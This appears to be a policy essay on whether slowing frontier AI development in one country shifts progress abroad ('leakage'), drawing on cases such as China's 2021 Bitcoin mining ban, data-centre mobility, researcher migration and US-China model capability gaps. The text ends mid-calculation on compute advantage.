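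China may be planning to follow the United States closely rather than sprint for the lead. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a "fast follow" strategy, in which China would spend about ten years catching up in chip production and accept weaker models in the meantime. It would use smuggled chips and stolen American advances to keep those models within one or two years of American ones. Under this strategy, China's speed depends heavily on what it can copy. But an American slowdown might persuade Beijing that it could take the lead much sooner, and it might then change its strategy.

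In *AI regulation* (2025), Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold study how governments and companies respond to each other. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply or evade. If they evade, the government can either tolerate the evasion or tighten enforcement, and companies may eventually leave the market. Countries also compete for AI investment, which lets companies play one government off against another. The threat of relocation may therefore weaken a rule before any company leaves.

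Lancieri and colleagues predict "strategic fragmentation", in which countries act independently on matters such as computing infrastructure and cooperate only when it benefits them, rather than all copying the most lenient country. They describe President Trump's executive order of January 2025, which rescinded several safety measures, as a possible invitation for companies to move to America, and they expect China to respond by strengthening its central control over data and models.

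### When followers depend on the leader

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical model of AI restraint, divides a follower's progress into its own research and the knowledge it gets from the leader (diffusion). In the model, diffusion ends if the follower overtakes the leader.

In the earlier example, a rule prevents ten months of progress at home, while rivals gain two months from new customers and chips. If rivals also lose three months because they have less to copy, progress abroad falls by one month overall, and the leakage rate is −10%.

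mtslive, in *America First*, a newsletter essay, points out a tension in the American debate. Some people who say that Chinese developers copy American models also say that China would overtake America if America slowed down. Both claims can be true. A follower might copy until it draws level, continue more slowly on its own, and still pass a leader that has stopped. But the more it depends on copying, the longer this would take.

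The essay acknowledges that its argument is speculative and that knowing how much of each new foreign model's capability comes from public American models would help to settle it. It also notes that Chinese laboratories pioneered several techniques that American laboratories now use. Slower Chinese progress could therefore hold back American developers too.

Leakage depends on the type of slowdown. If companies delay releasing new models but continue their research, rivals have fewer outputs to distill from, though thieves can still steal the unreleased models. The delay might even extend the companies' lead, but it would do little to reduce the risk of losing control of the most capable models inside the laboratories. Slower research would leave less to publish, copy or steal, but this would affect followers only after they had absorbed what the leader already knew.

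Security rules that protect models effectively can limit the spread of AI technology and so slow progress abroad without slowing it at home. CSIS found that nearly all the AI laws and frameworks it compared require developers to protect their models, including the weights (the numbers that determine how a model works).

### When rules spread abroad

Foreign companies must follow a country's product rules to sell there. The Brussels effect occurs when EU rules change what companies or governments do outside the EU. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) distinguishes a de facto effect, in which companies also sell the EU-compliant version of a product elsewhere, from a de jure effect, in which other governments adopt similar laws. Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C chargers after the EU required them is an example of a de facto effect.

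The California effect is the same process starting from California. The political scientist David Vogel coined the term in 1995, using car emissions as an example. Congress raised national standards to California's level in 1990, and four years later twelve eastern states asked to adopt California's newer, stricter standards.

Josephson used five conditions from Anu Bradford's book on the Brussels effect to judge which AI rules would spread from California. The state needs a large market, the ability to enforce its rules, and enough political support for strict ones. Companies must also be unable to escape a rule by moving whatever it covers elsewhere, and selling one compliant version everywhere must be cheaper than making two.

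The last condition depends on how early in development the two versions have to diverge. If a rule changes the training data, a company needs to train two models, which is expensive. Siegmann and Anderljung call this "early forking". If a rule only requires a notice that the customer is talking to a chatbot, the company can add it at the end for one market.

Josephson estimated an 80% chance of a de facto California effect for a data privacy rule requiring safety features in any model trained on Californians' personal data. Wherever they train, developers cannot reliably remove all Californians from a dataset that covers much of the internet. The estimate was also about 80% for rules like the EU's AI Act, which are stricter for riskier uses.

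The estimate was only 20% for safety requirements that apply above a training compute threshold. Josephson found almost no public demand for such rules in 2022. He also thought a company could cheaply save a copy of a model before its training reached the threshold and sell that version in California.

These percentages are one author's judgements, and they mostly concern the spread of rules within the United States. Part of the reasoning about compute is also out of date. In September 2025, California passed a law that covers large developers whose models exceed a compute threshold. New York amended its own law to match in March 2026. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan call this a "remarkably rapid example of the Sacramento Effect" in *The new frontier*. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). But this is a de jure effect, in which legislatures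 copy one another, and it does not show that Josephson was wrong about companies, which could still offer different versions in different places.

CSIS doubts that the similarities between American and European rules come from a Brussels effect. Many of the same companies, researchers and campaigners helped shape both, and the compute threshold in most of the American state bills came from an order by President Biden.

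Siegmann and Anderljung thought a de jure Brussels effect was more likely in China than in the United States, because China had adopted many EU-inspired laws before. But companies often make separate products for the Chinese market, which weakens the de facto effect. Lancieri and colleagues consider a Brussels effect for AI unlikely in the short to medium term, noting that Meta and Apple have delayed or avoided launching their latest AI models in Europe.

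The most demanding American state bills have failed, and the rules that have spread so far mainly require developers to assess risks and publish safety plans. Such rules might make foreign development safer without slowing it. In that case, they would reduce the risk ratio (the danger of a given amount of progress abroad relative to that of the same progress at home) but leave the leakage rate unchanged.

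Pacing is less likely to spread through the market, because customers don't usually care how fast a company built the model they buy. A government could make market access depend on how a developer trains its models, but this would work only on developers who want to sell in that country. Marwala suggests something similar with "governance passports", which would record how developers train, test and monitor their systems.

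### Where the carbon analogy breaks

The risk from an AI model depends on who builds it and how, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it. *Agreements Have a Clock* treats the follower as a separate source of possible global catastrophe, a danger that the follower's own safety knowledge reduces. If a month of progress abroad is five times as risky as a month at home, two extra months abroad cancel the benefit of preventing ten months at home. If the risk is equal, the two extra months cancel only a fifth of that benefit.

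The same leakage rate can produce very different risks depending on the route. An American laboratory that moves abroad may take its safety team along, while a foreign rival that wins the laboratory's customers will follow its own practices.

Emissions also add up, so every extra tonne makes climate change slightly worse. Some AI risks add up in the same way. For example, each additional model that can help with biological weapons may put them within reach of more people. But the risk of losing control of AI may depend mostly on who first builds a system that can escape human control. In that case, two extra months of progress might make no difference to a follower that is a year behind, but might put it in the lead if it is one month behind.

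AI leakage is largely about timing, whereas carbon leakage is about quantities of emissions. Pacing usually delays a model rather than preventing it, and the benefit depends on what people do with the extra time. Leakage occurs when pacing in one country leads a foreign developer to reach a dangerous level of capability earlier than it otherwise would have.

Suppose two countries are advancing at the same speed, with the leader twelve months ahead. A rule then sets the leader back ten months and moves the follower forward two. This eliminates the lead, although the leakage rate is only 20%. An analyst who looks only at that rate would miss most of the change in the two countries' positions.

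The routes also work at different speeds. Customers can switch to foreign providers within weeks, while a new data centre takes much longer to build, so leakage measured in the first year of a rule may be a poor guide to leakage in the fifth year.

Finally, ideas spread more easily than fuel, because any number of laboratories can use the same training method, while only one buyer can burn a given tonne of coal. Technology could therefore spread enough to determine whether AI leakage is positive or negative.

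| Route | Likely effect on progress abroad | Evidence that would measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Relocation | Faster | Training runs, data centres and staff that leave because of a rule |
| Customers and revenue | Faster, if rivals can turn money into progress | Customers who switch after a delay, and what rivals do with the revenue |
| Chips | Faster, unless export controls hold | Foreign purchases and rentals after domestic demand falls |
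| Researchers | Uncertain | Job moves between countries before and after a rule |
| Foreign governments | Faster if they race or relax, slower if they follow | Changes in funding, rules and enforcement after a foreign slowdown |
| Diffusion | Slower, while rivals are behind | Share of rivals' progress that comes from the leader's methods, outputs or weights |
| Spread of rules | Slower or unchanged, but possibly safer | Foreign laws and products that adopt the same standard |

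## How easily can AI developers move to another country?

A frontier AI company can change its legal seat within months, but it can't take its data centres with it. Its researchers can move more easily, though visas and travel bans hold many of them back. Companies have often warned that AI rules would drive them out, but there is little evidence that they have left. The best-documented case of operators moving their computing to escape a rule comes from Bitcoin mining, which is much easier to move than frontier training.

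### Where AI compute sits

In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China had 15%, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. GPUs are the processors that train most AI models. The largest sites follow a similar pattern. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that Epoch counted more than 60 very large AI data centres in July 2026, including some still under construction, and that China had three of the top 60. These sites account for only about 27% of the world's AI compute. By September, Epoch's *AI data centers* database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute.

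Chip ownership also matters. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Some of their data centres are abroad, and an American rule would cover those only if it applied to American companies wherever they operate.

### What keeps data centres in place

In *The Compute Coalition*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins and colleagues (2026) modelled what makes a country attractive for AI data centres. They found that the time it takes to get power matters most, and that energy prices and tax incentives, which policymakers often emphasise, are secondary. American projects move faster than those in most other countries, so a developer that left would usually wait longer.

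Past investment also discourages a move. The Carnegie Endowment report projects that the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026. A company can ship its chips, but not its buildings, cooling systems or grid connections. It could recover some of the money by selling these or using them to serve customers, but it would have to pay for a second set abroad.

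The United States also requires licences to export its most advanced AI chips to many countries, including the Gulf states. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed two Gulf companies, G42 and Humain, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, far fewer than the largest American sites hold. A government that had just slowed its own developers would have little reason to approve a much larger shipment that helped them move abroad.

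Running costs are a weaker obstacle. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026), a World Bank working paper, modelled trade in AI compute among 85 countries. Production costs differed by only 12–20%, because hardware makes up most of the cost and sells at world prices. Modest problems with regulation, finance or trust can cancel the advantage of cheap power. Developers would therefore save little by moving, but their running costs would not rise much either if they moved for another reason, such as a rule that stopped them from training at all.

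Some American computing may move abroad even without an AI safety rule. *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, published by the Arab Gulf States Institute in September 2026, says that Silicon Valley is exploring ways to offshore some of its demand, and that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates want to capture it. The Carnegie report describes the pressures at home as limited grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition. Sites built abroad for these reasons would give developers somewhere to go if a safety rule came later. They would also bring new dangers. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm a rival.

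### Which workloads could shift

The German Environment Agency commissioned *Carbon leakage in AI-driven data center growth* (Schmid, Coroamă and colleagues, 2025) to study whether carbon prices would push AI computing out of Europe. The study distinguishes two kinds of leakage. In the short term, a company can send a computing job over the internet to an existing data centre elsewhere. In the long term, it can build its next data centre in another country.

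For the short term, the study estimated how much work could move:

work that can shift = the smaller of (work that could run elsewhere) and (idle capacity to receive it)

The study estimated that AI used 43 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, half for training and half for inference (running a finished model for its users). It assumed that 60% of training and 40% of inference, 21.5 terawatt-hours in total, could run elsewhere. But experts told the researchers that AI chips were already busy at least 80% of the time, which left at most 8.6 terawatt-hours of idle capacity worldwide. So no more than a fifth of the work could shift, even though half of it was flexible. For 2028, the study assumed lower flexibility and much higher demand, and the limit was again a fifth.

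Training is easier to move than inference because no user is waiting for an answer. It can still be hard to move if the training data is very large, or if the law restricts where the data may go, as with medical records. Most inference could also run far from users. A natural conversation tolerates a delay of about 300 milliseconds, and an early video conference over a 27,000-kilometre connection stayed within that. Self-driving cars and some kinds of patient monitoring need faster responses.

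The 60% and 40% shares are assumptions. Schmid and colleagues found no measurements in the literature and called for research on the question. Their limit on idle capacity is more useful for AI rules, because a developer can't rent chips that someone else is using, whatever its reason for moving. The limit is tighter for frontier training, which needs a large block of chips at once, because the idle capacity is scattered across many data centres.

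Schmid and colleagues concluded that carbon prices were unlikely to cause much leakage from AI data centres. Energy made up only about 6% of the cost of developing GPT-4 and 4% of the cost of developing Gemini 1.0 Ultra, two earlier frontier models. AI companies also cared more about growing quickly and securing power than about saving on electricity. According to one expert, even the European energy crisis of 2022–2023 did not cause a major shift of rented data-centre capacity out of Europe.

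This conclusion doesn't apply to pacing. A carbon price makes a training run slightly more expensive, while a pacing rule could delay it for months or forbid it. A company that ignores a small extra cost might still move to avoid a ban. Schmid and colleagues themselves thought that local moratoriums on building data centres might push projects into less regulated areas, though they expected no such shift from the EU's AI Act because of its wide reach.

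### When a rule attracts data centres

Some rules bring computing into a country. Many governments restrict the transfer of personal data abroad, which gives companies a reason to process it locally. *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography* (Kässi and Lehdonvirta, 2026) covers data-centre openings in 158 countries from 2010 to 2024. During that time, 71 of them adopted rules at least as strict as the EU's privacy law, the GDPR.

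In countries whose industries mostly sell to consumers, about 1.3 more data centres opened each year after the rules tightened, an increase of a third. The estimate across all countries was a 21% increase, but it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Poorer countries and those whose industries mainly supply other businesses showed no measurable response.

Kässi and Lehdonvirta tested other explanations for the result. Openings had not been rising faster in these countries before the rules changed. Cryptocurrency mining facilities, which handle no personal data, did not increase afterwards. Openings in neighbouring countries did not fall either, so the new sites were probably not diverted from there. This last test could not detect moves between distant regions, such as from the United States to Europe.

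The extra data centres do not show that strict rules increased total computing. Privacy rules also make data processing more expensive, and in Kässi and Lehdonvirta's model companies can do less of it in total while doing more of it at home. The study also measures the number of sites rather than their capacity, so a huge training centre counts the same as a small facility. It is good evidence that a rule tied to a country's customers need not push computing abroad, but it does not show what a rule restricting training itself would do.

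### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

China's 2021 ban on cryptocurrency mining is the closest thing to an experiment on whether computing moves when a government forbids it. Bitcoin miners run machines that compete to guess a number, and the winner receives new bitcoins. The hashrate, which is the network's total guesses per second, measures how much computing miners do. Before the ban, China had a larger share of the hashrate than any other country.

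*Geographic shift* (Rauchs, Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2021) reported that the global Bitcoin hashrate fell by 38% in June 2021, roughly China's share at the time. It reached its low point on 27 June. By 21 December it had almost returned to its pre-ban level, and in February 2022 it set a new record, according to the Centre's *Bitcoin mining* (2022).

| Country | Share before the ban | August 2021 | January 2022 |
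|---|---|---|---|
| China | about 44% | 0% | 21% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% |
| Russia | 7% | 11% | 5% |

China's reported share of world mining was zero in July and August, then 22% in September. Miners could not have built so many hidden sites in a month. The Cambridge researchers think that many had never left and had used foreign internet connections to disguise their location. Some of the apparent relocation was therefore concealment. In October 2025 China still had the third-largest share of world mining, at 14%, according to Blockhead's *China Reclaims Position as Major Bitcoin Mining Hub Despite 2021 Ban* (2025).

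Kazakhstan's share of mining fell again for a different reason. After the miners arrived, the country had repeated power cuts, and the government raised taxes on mining and began to act against unregistered operators. A government that welcomes fleeing companies may change its mind once they cause problems.

The hashrate fully recovered within six months, but some of that recovery probably came from growth that would have happened without the ban. The leakage rate was therefore probably below 100%.

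George, Han and Salvo (2026), in *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries*, estimated the leakage rate from electricity use. They looked at Chinese provinces and American states before and after the ban, and compared places with a lot of mining to places with little. Monthly electricity use fell by 1,692 gigawatt-hours in each of four Chinese mining provinces and rose by 419 in each of five American mining states:

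leakage rate = (5 × 419) ÷ (4 × 1,692) = 31%

Trade data support the link. After the ban, American imports of mining machines rose by 58% relative to imports of similar electronics. The increase peaked several months later, so even this very mobile industry took time to move.

The 31% is a rough estimate. When George and colleagues analysed the two countries separately, they found that electricity use fell by 4,679 gigawatt-hours a month in China and rose by 2,078 in the United States, which would make the rate 44%. Their estimate of the Chinese fall has a wide margin of error. The calculation also leaves out Kazakhstan and other destinations, although they found no significant rise in electricity use in mining countries other than the United States. A rate between a third and a half seems reasonable.

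### Did mining become dirtier?

Researchers can also use the ban to test whether an activity does more harm after it moves. In *Revisiting Bitcoin's carbon footprint*, de Vries, Gallersdörfer and colleagues (2022) combined the locations of miners with each country's mix of power sources, and estimated that Bitcoin's emissions per unit of electricity were 17% higher in August 2021 than the average for 2020. Renewable sources supplied 25% of the electricity, down from 42%, while the share of natural gas doubled to 31%.

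Miners had lost access to cheap hydropower in Sichuan and Yunnan. Many who went to Kazakhstan used electricity from old, inefficient coal plants. De Vries told Fortune (2022) that coal power there is 50% more carbon-intensive than in China. As a result, emissions per unit of electricity rose even though coal's share of the miners' electricity fell from 39% to 30%.

De Vries and colleagues used data from mining groups that represent 44% of the network, and each country's average power mix. An average can mislead because the plants that respond to extra demand may be dirtier than the rest. George and colleagues found that when miners left China, fossil-fuel plants cut their output, while Sichuan and Yunnan sent more electricity to other provinces. The hydropower wasn't wasted, so the ban reduced emissions in China by more than the average mix suggests. In the United States, old coal plants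 in mining states ran 1.8 more hours a day.

On these estimates, the increase in American fossil-fuel generation offset 37% of the Chinese reduction, compared with 31% for electricity as a whole. Mining moved to dirtier power, but the ban still reduced the two countries' combined fossil-fuel generation.

### Why frontier training is harder to move than mining

In May 2021 about 2.9 million machines were mining bitcoins. Each machine works independently, so a miner can move ten or ten thousand of them and start earning as soon as they have power. But the chips in a frontier training run constantly exchange results, so a developer needs tens of thousands of them connected by very fast links. If the developer moves only half of the chips to another place, that half is of little use for the same run.

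Many mining companies also prepare for trouble by keeping their machines in shipping containers that they can move quickly, as George and colleagues note, while AI data centres require investment in advanced cooling and fibre-optic connections. Miners leaving China could also go to places that already had a mining industry, such as Texas and Georgia. An American AI developer would find few data centres in the world as large as its own. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

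Hiding would also be harder for AI developers than it was for underground cryptocurrency miners in China, who spread out over small sites and used off-grid electricity. Epoch finds large AI data centres using satellite images and building permits, and a government could do the same with better information.

George and colleagues think AI could still be very mobile, because cloud companies can redirect computing jobs between data centres around the world. They can do this with inference and smaller training runs, but only if the receiving data centre has idle chips.

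A rule that is drafted too narrowly could also fail even if AI chips stay in the country. In September 2022 Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, switched to a method that needs almost no computing. Many of its miners began to use their ordinary GPUs to mine other currencies, which offset roughly 30% of the reduction almost immediately. A company barred from training a larger model could likewise use its chips for research that the rule doesn't cover.

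### Have companies left because of AI rules?

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in London in May 2023 that the company would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would "cease operating" in Europe if it could not. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The company announced an office in Dublin that September, and in July 2025 it said it would sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models.

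Even if OpenAI had carried out the threat, it would have withdrawn a product rather than moved its research, which was mainly in San Francisco. When Italy's privacy regulator acted against ChatGPT in March 2023, OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks while it made changes, and its developers kept working as before. Meta likewise kept some of its models out of Europe without moving its AI research. Withholding a product can cause displacement even when the developer doesn't relocate.

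A similar dispute arose in California over SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic harms. OpenAI warned in August 2024 that the bill could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that it would apply to any company doing business in California, so developers could not avoid it by moving their headquarters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, so neither claim was tested.

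California's later law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. There is no well-documented case of a frontier developer leaving the state because of it, but this is weak evidence about how developers would respond to a law that slowed AI. Writing and publishing a safety framework costs far less than moving a laboratory, and SB 53 doesn't limit how fast anyone trains a model.

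The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French developer Mistral signed the voluntary code that explains how to meet them. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the Act applies to companies whether or not they sign. Mistral is the most informative example for relocation because it is one of the few leading developers based in the EU. Its chief executive had joined other business leaders in asking for a two-year delay to parts of the Act, but the company stayed in Paris.

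Companies change their legal home when doing so is easy. Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* describes how Tesla and SpaceX reincorporated in Texas after a ruling made it easier for companies to leave Delaware. They needed approval from a simple majority of shareholders and did not have to move any engineers. Reincorporating changes which company law applies to a company, but does not exempt it from rules based on where it trains or sells its models.

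A foreign company can also buy an AI developer without moving its work abroad. In their history of British AI policy, *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) call DeepMind the most influential British AI company, although Google bought it in 2014. DeepMind is still based in London. Foreign buyers often care more about getting the team than about where it works, and the team may not want to move.

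### Manus and Beijing's response

Manus is one of the clearest cases of an AI company that moved to another country. The start-up launched its AI agent, a system that carries out tasks such as research or booking travel, from China in March 2025. That summer it moved its headquarters to Singapore, took several dozen core technical staff with it and dismissed most of its remaining employees in China. It had just raised money from an American investor, and American rules limit investment in Chinese AI. Manus moved to gain access to foreign capital and customers rather than to avoid strict safety rules.

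Manus could leave quickly because it did not train frontier models. Its agent ran on models from other companies, including Anthropic, so the company needed engineers and rented computing power but no large data centre of its own.

Meta announced in December 2025 that it would buy Manus, reportedly for more than $2 billion. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and foreign investment. The Financial Times reported in March that China had barred two of Manus's founders from leaving the country. In April Beijing prohibited the purchase and told the parties to withdraw from it.

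So the Chinese government was willing to claim authority over technology and people that had already moved to Singapore, and other Chinese founders will notice. The United States could also restrict departing companies from transferring AI technology, but would probably find it harder to stop their founders from travelling.

### Can researchers move more easily?

Researchers have moved between countries in large numbers, mostly for education and jobs. The Global AI Talent Tracker, by the think tank MacroPolo, covers researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Among the top fifth of these researchers, the share working in the United States fell from 59% in 2019 to 42% in 2022, and the share working in China rose from 11% to 28%.

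China trained many more researchers and more of them stayed, so this does not mean that researchers left America for China. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment followed up 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who had worked at American institutions in 2019, and found that 87 still did, despite six years of political tension.

Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 reports, however, that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. An American slowdown might reduce that number further, and researchers who never come are harder to count than those who leave.

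Visa rules affect where companies put jobs. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for H-1B visas, which American companies use to hire skilled foreigners. The economist Britta Glennon had earlier found that for each H-1B visa rejected because of limits on their number, multinational companies hired about 0.4 people at their foreign subsidiaries, and the most international companies hired about 0.9. Many of the jobs went to Canada, India and China.

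These figures resemble a leakage rate of 40–90%, much higher than for electricity in the Bitcoin case. But a visa limit keeps a worker out of the country while the company still wants the work done, whereas a pacing rule would restrict the work itself. An American company could not avoid a pacing rule through a Canadian subsidiary if the rule also covered the subsidiary.

China discourages its AI experts from leaving. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they might reveal secrets. Some DeepSeek employees reportedly had to hand in their passports. Such limits may also deter people from moving to China, since they can't be sure they would be allowed to leave.

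A few researchers moving can still matter. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI in 2025 and became chief AI scientist at Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies. A rival can use what such a researcher knows without hiring a large team, so the number of researchers who move is a poor measure of how much knowledge moves with them.

### The American stem-cell limits of 2001

Researchers have measured how scientists responded when one country, the United States, limited stem-cell research. Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, and researchers obtain them by destroying embryos. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still create and study new ones with private or state money.

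In *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), the economists Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern examined the effects. They tracked later papers that cited the field's founding work, and compared American and foreign output with output in RNA interference, another young field. American stem-cell research fell 35–40% below the level they would have expected without the policy.

Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003. Researchers at elite American universities and those with foreign partners then accounted for much of the recovery. In 2004, California's voters approved $3 billion for stem-cell research, which gave scientists another reason to stay. A few left, such as Roger Pedersen, who moved from San Francisco to the University of Cambridge in 2001, but American scientists could find new funding or a foreign collaborator without emigrating.

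The 35–40% reduction is domestic, and the study does not estimate how much extra research took place abroad because of it. The study also examines a limit on public money, while private companies pay for most frontier AI. A foreign partner could easily provide what an American stem-cell researcher lacked, because a stem-cell laboratory needs far less equipment than a frontier AI developer. An AI researcher's foreign partner would need a very large number of chips.

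### How mobile is each input?

The ratings below are judgements based on these cases, because nobody has measured how AI developers respond to a binding limit on frontier training. The ratings assume the home government makes no special effort to stop developers from moving abroad.

| Input | Within a year | Over five years or more | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running existing models | Moderate | High | Idle chips abroad |
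| Frontier training | Low | Moderate | Large clusters and electricity |
| Chips already installed | Low | Low, as they soon become outdated | Export licences and new sites |
| New data centres | Low | Moderate to high | Power, permits and chip supply |
| A company's legal seat | High | High | Few, but moving it rarely avoids a rule |
| A frontier developer's whole operation | Low | Moderate | Compute, staff and government approval |
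| Individual researchers | Moderate | Moderate to high | Visas, travel limits and access to compute |

A slowdown of less than a year would therefore probably move little frontier training abroad, because a company would still be waiting for electricity there when the rule ended. If the company expected the rule to last many years, it could make its next round of investments in another country, as companies covered by China's pilot carbon markets did within about three years.

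AI itself could change these ratings. Inference Magazine points out that AI agents, unlike human workers, can move between data centres. If agents come to do most AI research, a developer could transfer much of its research capacity by copying files, and its mobility would depend mainly on where it could find chips.

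## If the leading country slows, how fast do rivals catch up?

The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai already train models close to the American ones with their own staff, so they don't need anyone to move to China. Most estimates from 2026 put them between four and nine months behind. An American slowdown could help them through displacement, for example by sending them customers. Even without this help, a slowdown would let them close the gap.

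How soon they would draw level depends on the gap and on the two countries' speeds:

time to catch up = gap ÷ (follower's speed − leader's speed)

Suppose America leads China by eight months of progress and both normally advance at the same speed. If America stops, China catches up in eight months. If America continues at half speed, China catches up in 16. In both cases America loses its lead without any leakage, because China is moving no faster than before. If new customers let Chinese developers go 10% faster while America stays at half speed, they catch up in about 13 months. The leakage rate is then 20%, since they gain a tenth of a month of progress for every half month that America gives up.

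### How far behind are Chinese models?

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tests AI models. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one index of capability. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), compares Moonshot's Kimi K3 with American models on two indexes. Dan Wang's *America and China*, an essay for the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency, gives a range for the leading laboratories.

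| Published in 2026 | Source | Chinese models | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Epoch AI | Best models since 2023 | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| May | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| July | scaling01, using the Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3 | About 1.5 |
| July | scaling01, using Epoch's index | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| November | Freedom Frequency | Leading laboratories | 6 to 9 |

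CAISI's method comes from the statistics of school exams. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions:

chance of solving a task = σ(model's capability − task's difficulty)

The function σ turns any number into a probability, which is one half when capability equals difficulty and approaches 1 as capability increases further. CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek V4 Pro's estimated capability was about the same as that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

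DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of only two months. CAISI found a larger gap mainly because it included tests that DeepSeek did not report. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can train for a public test, even unintentionally, so the private test is better evidence of general ability. CAISI also chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not select them based on how well American models scored.

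How far behind Kimi K3 appears depends heavily on the index. K3 almost caught up on the Artificial Analysis index, 58% of which consists of agent tasks and short programming problems. For its own index, Epoch estimates how hard each benchmark is and infers general capability, which scaling01 considers the better measure. On difficult mathematics, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which is seven months older.

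The gap is smallest in surveys of users. Business Today (2026) quotes Stanford University's AI Index as saying the gap between the two countries "has effectively closed", with an American lead of 2.7% in March. That month, according to Stanford HAI (2026), Anthropic's best model had a rating of 1,503 on a site where people vote for the answer they prefer, and Alibaba's had 1,449. Under the usual formula for such ratings, people would choose Anthropic's answer about 58% of the time. But if both models can handle most of what people ask, the votes are a poor measure of how the models compare on the hardest tasks.

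In July, China's Kimi K3 was far behind the top American models in cyberattack ability. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) included a test of whether models can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. K3's overall score was 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. An analysis of catastrophic risk should give this gap more weight than user preferences.

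The figures in the table measure how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese ones are now. To analyze a slowdown, we need to know instead how long Chinese developers would take to reach the current American level. In July, Moonshot's K3 was about 5.5 points behind Anthropic's Mythos Preview on Epoch's index, and Moonshot was gaining 13.8 points a year. At that rate, Moonshot would match Mythos Preview in late December, nearly nine months after its release.

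A gap in months can also stay small while the gap in capability grows. Epoch AI reported in May that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and which are mostly Chinese, had trailed closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. Epoch AI estimated that the frontier had risen 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take about seven months. An 8-point gap could equal four months only if the frontier was moving unusually fast in early 2026.

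The evidence from newer models is mixed. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that Moonshot's latest model matched a closed American model within 93 days. But it was still 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on the Artificial Analysis index.

Six to nine months seems a reasonable estimate of how far Chinese developers trail American ones in general capability, with a smaller gap on everyday tasks. In September, Amodei warned that a dangerous swarm of agents was 6 to 12 months away. If American developers reached that point on schedule and Chinese ones were eight months behind, Chinese developers would reach it 14 to 20 months after the warning.

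### What a nine-to-one lead in compute could buy

The US has a short lead in models but a large lead in compute. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, argues that the US could therefore pace AI development without too much risk to its security. Pacing means limiting research and development, for example by capping the compute that companies use for it, while they continue to sell and use AI. Parrack takes the safety case for pacing as given and considers only its effect on American security.

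Parrack puts the American advantage in compute at about nine to one. Freedom Frequency puts it at roughly seven to one, and Epoch AI's national shares for May 2025 give a ratio of five to one. Such estimates can differ depending on whether they count the chips inside a country or the chips that its companies control or rent abroad.

A leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, presumably because more large developers share the American total. Parrack estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast, if both have equally capable models. Researchers can run many experiments at once, but some experiments have to wait for the results of others, so speed rises more slowly than compute. The estimate is close to a square root:

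3.5^0.5 ≈ 1.9

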